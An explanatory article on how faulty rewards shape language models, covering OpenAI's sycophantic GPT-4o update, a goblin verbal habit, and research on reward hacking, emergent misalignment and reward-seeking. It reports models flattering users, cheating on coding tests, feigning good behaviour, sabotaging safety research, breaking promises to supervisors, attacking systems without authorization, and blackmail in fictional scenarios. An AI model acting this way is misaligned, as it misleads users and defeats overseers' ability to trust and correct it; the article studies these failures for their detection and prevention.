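The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users give replies. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, before combining them in one model. OpenAI's early assessment is that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI has not published the weight it gave each reward signal or explained what the primary one measured.

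In an invented example, the model writes a candid reply and a flattering reply to the question about the cereal cafe. Each reply's reward is its primary score plus $w$ times its user score.

| Reply | Primary score | User score | Total at $w$ = 0.2 | Total at $w$ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.3 | **0.86** | 0.95 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.78 | **1.05** |

The candid reply leads by 0.2 on the primary score and trails by 0.6 on the user score. The totals are equal when

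$$w = \frac{0.8 - 0.6}{0.9 - 0.3} = \frac{1}{3}$$

With any larger weight, training favours flattery, even though the primary scores haven't changed. If the developer keeps the weights adding up to 1, raising $w$ also lowers the primary signal's weight, so the threshold is only 0.25.

Testing each change separately can miss the problem. At a weight of 0.2, user ratings cut the candid reply's lead from 0.20 to 0.08. Suppose another change in the same update takes off 0.10. The candid reply still leads with either change alone, but with both it trails by 0.02.

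OpenAI hasn't said which algorithm it used. With GRPO, even that small deficit would reverse the whole update in a group of two replies, because GRPO removes the scale of the rewards. Over many prompts the change would be more gradual, because each prompt has its own threshold.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite about the cause than OpenAI was. They report that OpenAI teams examined the update and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. But neither account mentions a training run without the new reward, which would be the clearest way to separate its effect from those of the other changes.

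### A controlled test with heart reactions

Meta published a comparison of this kind in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta chatbot's replies users would give a heart. They then trained three versions of a 70B Llama model. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

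| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Replies became more cheerful, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. Users often leave a heart when they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one in the training data. At the highest weight, the model sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who hadn't finished.

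The reward model predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained on hearts, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. The policy exploited the reward model anyway. Meta also gave each reward its own set of prompts, but helpfulness still fell because both rewards were training the same model.

Han and colleagues suggest counting the heart score only when the helpfulness score is high. In the cereal cafe example, a gate that required a primary score of 0.7 would give the flattering reply no credit for its user score, so the candid reply would win at any weight. But the gate can stop only flattery that the primary signal detects. A more skilful flattering reply with a primary score of 0.75 would pass the gate and win at any weight above 0.083.

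Meta's experiment didn't measure sycophancy, but a study in Science led by Myra Cheng and Dan Jurafsky provides evidence that users prefer sycophantic models. According to The Decoder, the study also found that 11 leading models validated users' actions 49% more often than humans did, and that a single sycophantic interaction made participants less willing to apologise or repair a relationship. A thumbs-up can therefore reward a reply that leaves the user worse off. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so negative ratings may be safer to train on, although candid replies will attract some too.

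### Expert testers against A/B tests

The graders also gave conflicting evidence about whether to release the update. OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. The A/B tests did too. In these, OpenAI gave the new model to a small share of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

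OpenAI also asks experienced model designers to talk to each new model, which it calls a "vibe check". Some of them said the updated model's behaviour felt slightly off. Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

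No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines discouraged it and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". The programmer and blogger Simon Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks.

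The A/B tests were a poor check on this model. OpenAI had trained it on users' ratings and then tested it partly on users' ratings, so a good result might show only that the training had worked. The offline tests didn't depend on users' approval, but they didn't measure flattery either, so the expert testers were the graders most likely to notice it.

The testers were right about this update, but OpenAI doesn't say how often they had been uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine, so outsiders can't estimate how many good releases a veto would have blocked. A delay would have made sense even if the testers had been wrong, because their doubts were a reason to build the missing test. OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle, so waiting would probably have done little harm.

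### The rollback and what OpenAI promised

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to reduce the model's flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

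OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but it was also sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it dated from late March and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained publicly about "the last couple of" updates, including this one. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. The reward added in April therefore can't explain all of ChatGPT's sycophancy.

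In its account of 2 May, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and A/B tests looked good. Expert testers' concerns could therefore block a launch, though OpenAI didn't say how many testers must object or who decides. OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, let volunteers try some models early, and explain the known limitations of even small updates.

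OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published on 29 April, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It did not promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward, though keeping them only for evaluating models would have made them a better check on training. Long-term satisfaction is hard to measure. Han and colleagues warn that slow signals, such as whether users keep coming back, can be much harder to predict from a model's responses. Return visits can also favour flattery, since HH did well on daily return visits in the A/B tests.

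### How later models scored

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how the company scored the responses of GPT-5, released in August 2025, for sycophancy and used the score in training to add a reward against it. On a fixed set of conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and the reasoning version 0.040 (lower is better). In early tests with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI doesn't say whether a held-out grader produced these figures.

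An independent test also found a large improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user in 14 scenarios involving conspiracy theories, mania or pseudoscience. Research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT and graded the replies over 20 turns. GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5, counting sycophancy, escalation, reinforcing delusions and bad advice. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per turn, and it flattered the user more often than it pushed back. The scenarios were designed to be difficult, so these rates don't describe ordinary use.

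Kirgis and colleagues also found that a test result can quickly go out of date. They compared two sets of GPT-5 tests run through the API, the connection that software developers use. In August, the model showed about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive. In October, the ratio had roughly reversed, though the model name was the same.

Many users found GPT-5 cold. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the company's announcement that it was making the model warmer and that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. In April, OpenAI had no such measurement to weigh against users' wishes. But commercial pressure continued. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

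The safety section of OpenAI's later *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) covers emotional reliance but gives no score for sycophancy. In simulated conversations, the model did slightly worse on emotional reliance than its predecessor, though the difference was not statistically significant. In tests with real users, OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses. It released the model and said it would investigate the disparities between the two sets of results.

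An outside test covers newer models. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models yes-or-no questions about 20 personal decisions with no correct answer, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. The table shows how often four OpenAI models agreed, depending on how the user asked.

| Model | "Is Luna the better choice?" | "Luna is the better choice, right?" | "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" |
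|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79% | 71% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 63% | 55% | 80% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61% | 42% | 74% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59% | 31% | 63% |

GPT-5 agreed less than GPT-4o with every wording, but adding "right?" lowered agreement by 8 points in both. It lowered agreement much more in the two newer models, though they still agreed more when the user sounded unsure. A plainly stated preference can have a larger effect. One version of GPT-5.6 agreed 28 points less often when the user added "right?", but 48 points more often when the user had "settled on" the option before asking.

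These are small personal choices, and a "no" may mean that the model declines to choose, so a model might respond differently to a delusion or a bad business plan. The results show how a sycophancy test can mislead. Parikh warns that if developers train models on requests worded much like the test, the models will pass it but still give way to a hesitant user, and recommends changing the test's wording with each release.

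## Behaviour that spread beyond the prompts where it was rewarded

A faulty grader can change how a model responds to prompts that grader never scored, even when developers route prompts to separate graders, as DeepSeek did for R1. Other graders may score the affected prompts, but they won't detect the problem if they measure something else, just as OpenAI's tests didn't detect the flattery in a GPT-4o update. OpenAI described a mostly harmless case involving goblins in 2026, and Anthropic had already produced a much more serious one in an experiment.

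### A reward for nerdiness that favoured goblins

ChatGPT used to offer several personalities, including one called Nerdy, whose instructions described a playful and wise mentor. OpenAI trained its models with a reward for adopting this style. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) explains that the reward also favoured metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures.

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't look alarming at the time. OpenAI was already checking the model for verbal habits because users had complained that it was overfamiliar. It counted these two words only because a safety researcher had noticed them in a few responses and asked to include them.

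Goblin mentions rose again with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at where they came from. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. These shares imply that goblin mentions were about 78 times as common in Nerdy responses as in all others.

The instructions could explain part of this, since they asked for playful language. To find out whether training had contributed, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare how each reward had scored responses to the same task with and without creature words. The Nerdy reward stood out, giving higher scores to the responses with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. A reward with no preference would do so in about half. OpenAI doesn't report how much higher the scores were, but even a small preference can matter if the other graders don't offset it.

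This comparison works only after someone has noticed which word to look for. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the reward only to Nerdy prompts. But as creature words became more common in Nerdy responses during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without the Nerdy prompt.

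When a habit starts out rare, even a large proportional rise can be almost impossible to notice. Suppose 4% of Nerdy responses and 0.05% of other responses mention a goblin, and training triples both rates. Anyone reading Nerdy responses would notice the jump to 12%. Someone reading 1,000 other responses would expect to find at most about one mention before training and one or two afterwards.

OpenAI thinks the habit first spread because the model generalized what it had learned from Nerdy prompts, and that reused training data may then have reinforced it:

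1. The reward favours playful responses, some of which mention goblins.
2. Reinforcement learning makes the model mention goblins more often.
3. OpenAI reuses some of the model's responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples.
4. The model trained on those examples mentions goblins more readily, and so do the responses it supplies for later training.

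A model trained to imitate an example learns all of its wording, including words that no grader meant to reward. The habit can therefore continue after the reward that started it has ended, which helps to explain what happened with GPT-5.5.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. It never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI searched its fine-tuning data and found many examples containing goblins and gremlins. It later found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as well, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. As a stopgap, OpenAI told the model in Codex's standing instructions not to mention such creatures unless this was "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin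 obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*.

The evidence that the Nerdy reward started the habit is good, but the contribution of the reused data is less certain. OpenAI doesn't report a training run without the reward or one without the reused examples, so the size of each effect is unknown.

Adding another grader of individual responses probably wouldn't have helped. One "little goblin" in an answer is harmless, and a sensible grader would not penalise it. The problem was how often goblins appeared, which is visible only across many responses.

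### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it in some of Anthropic's own coding environments, where passing a program's tests earned the reward and cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways no grader had rewarded, such as feigning good behaviour, cooperating with malicious users and sabotaging safety research. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces much broader misbehaviour.

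Anthropic then gave the model ordinary safety training, using preference-based rewards on chat prompts. Afterwards, the model behaved well in chat tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools and takes many actions in a row. The second grader's rewards had corrected the behaviour only in chat, where they were applied. A developer who tested the model only in chat would have concluded that the problem was gone.

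In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in smaller experiments. They fine-tuned models to write code with undisclosed security flaws, which is known to cause emergent misalignment, and combined this training with ordinary chat examples in various ways. They then asked the models general questions, such as how to make a quick buck, in a plain format and in one that resembled the training data. The table shows how often the answers were misaligned.

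| Model and training | Plain format | Format like the training data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% flawed code, 80% chat | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% flawed code, 10% chat | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, flawed code, then 10,000 chat examples | near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, flawed code that users requested for teaching | near zero | 7.1% |

Mixing in even a small share of chat examples made the answers look normal in the plain format, but much of the misbehaviour remained when the same questions were asked in a coding format. Chat training after the flawed code worked much better than mixing the two, leaving a misbehaviour rate of only 0.41%. So later chat training doesn't always hide a large problem, although it did in Anthropic's study.

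### Three remedies

MacDiarmid and colleagues found three remedies that worked, the most direct of which was to stop the model from cheating. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested this with a different model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained it with GRPO on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so an honest solution would usually fail. Models that learned to cheat became clearly more misaligned on tests unrelated to those problems, while models trained with the loopholes closed did not.

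Closing every loophole is difficult because developers have to find them all first. Anthropic also reduced the misbehaviour by extending its safety training beyond standard chat prompts.

The remaining remedy, inoculation prompting, leaves the faulty grader in place. During training, the developer tells the model that cheating is acceptable in this environment. The model still learns to cheat, but cheating no longer means defying the developer, so there is less reason for it to generalize into other kinds of defiance. Jose and Stastny report that it was the most reliable remedy in Anthropic's study. It also worked in their own replication, where inoculated models cheated but were about as well behaved elsewhere as models that had never learned to cheat. They cite another replication that found no measurable benefit.

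Inoculation can also leave misbehaviour that appears only in certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction to do so. When they later repeated the instruction and asked unrelated questions, 11.6% of the answers were misaligned if the model had trained on its own responses, and 21.6% if the responses came from another model. The lower figure is more relevant to reinforcement learning, which also trains a model on its own responses. The model trained on its own responses gave no misaligned answers when the instruction was harmless or had the opposite meaning.

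Jose and Stastny tried to inoculate a model in advance, so that developers wouldn't have to change the prompts during training. They fine-tuned it on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as a helpful way to find flaws in training environments. The model then spoke favourably of cheating and held to this view in debate. But when it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned overall, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs with no inoculation. A second grader that only checked the model's stated opinions would have rated the inoculation a success.

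### Whether a model follows its grader

Behaviour may spread this way because the model learns to pursue whatever its grader rewards, a tendency called reward-seeking. This is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards good work, a model that acts to please its grader behaves the same way as one that acts to help the user. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint study by OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two kinds of model by changing what a model believed its grader would reward.

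Stating the grader's wishes in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model may suspect a test. The researchers instead fine-tuned the model on invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy learned that the grader prefers a certain coding style and that users prefer the opposite. Another copy learned the reverse. If $f$ is the style, the measure is

$$\text{gap} = \text{rate of } f \text{ when the grader wants it} - \text{rate of } f \text{ when users want it}$$

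The contrast between the grader's preference and the users' matters because, if the documents mentioned only the grader's, a helpful model might assume that users shared it and change its style for their sake.

To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom each model had been trained to please. The exception was the model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of coding tasks. The original model already favoured the grader, and the researchers think the training was too weak to reverse that.

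They then applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, leadership and an invented EU law. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, its tendency to side with one over the other changed much less. So the model hadn't simply become more responsive to authority in general.

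In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could only complete its task by using it. According to the documents, either the grader rewarded finishing the task and leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
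| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time, so it already behaved as if finishing the task was what mattered. A more capable model might also learn more from the documents, which would widen the gap without any change in its motives. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations and found that none accounted for the trend.

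Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. After Redwood Research trained models to exploit their graders, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce this tendency. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) compared the open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and found no such effect. The amount of training, the environments or the model could explain the difference.

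In a later Anthropic study, *training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model in 80 production environments that they knew it could exploit. In simulated security tests, the model attacked computer systems without authorization to score better on its task, which it had never done before this training. Its written reasoning was strongly focused on satisfying the grader. But when there was no obvious grader and misbehaviour would earn no reward, the model seemed well behaved. The model in Anthropic's 2025 study had sabotaged research, but the researchers found no sign of that in this one, so the same kind of faulty reward can lead to different kinds of misbehaviour.

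### What a second grader has to cover

A second grader can reveal the first one's error only if it scores responses in which the effect appears. Those responses included ordinary conversations as well as Nerdy ones for the goblins, and agentic tasks as well as chats for the coding rewards.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap of this kind in Anthropic's training of the released Claude 4 models. Nearly all the environments used to train them for harmlessness were chats without tools. This had been enough for earlier models, which people used mostly for chat, but in fictional agentic scenarios Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage. The researchers attribute this mainly to the gap in safety training rather than to a faulty reward. When they added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to some of the chat environments, behaviour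 in the scenarios improved slightly faster, even though the model never needed the tools.

Sending agentic responses to a grader built for chat may not be enough. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in scenarios like those in the test, using a language model to filter out bad examples. This lowered misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Selecting examples with the preference model from Claude's usual training worked even less well. They believe the preference model was poor at recognising good behaviour in such scenarios.

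The tests also have to differ from the training data. Misbehaviour on the test fell to about 3% when the training examples explained the reasons for behaving well, and to about 1% when there were more of them. But these examples were so similar to the test that training on them barely improved behaviour in a broader audit, so the test result was misleading. A much smaller set of chats, in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, also lowered the rate to about 1% and gave better results in the audit.

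Those chats involved no tools, so safety training doesn't have to resemble the tasks it is meant to improve. The effects of rewarding good behaviour can spread too. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) rewarded GPT-OSS-20B for traits such as truthfulness. They saw improvements in areas outside the training, as OpenAI had in an earlier study, but the effect was much weaker in other models. Because this spread is unreliable, developers still need agentic tests to find out whether chat training has worked.

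Detecting a rare fault requires many responses. At the 0.41% rate that Dubiński and colleagues measured, a test of 100 independent responses would find no misbehaviour about two-thirds of the time. To detect a verbal habit, the grader also has to compare how often it appears in different versions of the model, since no single response is wrong.

A reward-seeking model's test results may depend on what it thinks the test rewards. The late o3 checkpoint broke its promise 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and 87% of the time when it believed the opposite. A developer who tested only the first case would have had no reason to expect the second result. The test therefore has to include cases in which the model expects to gain by misbehaving.
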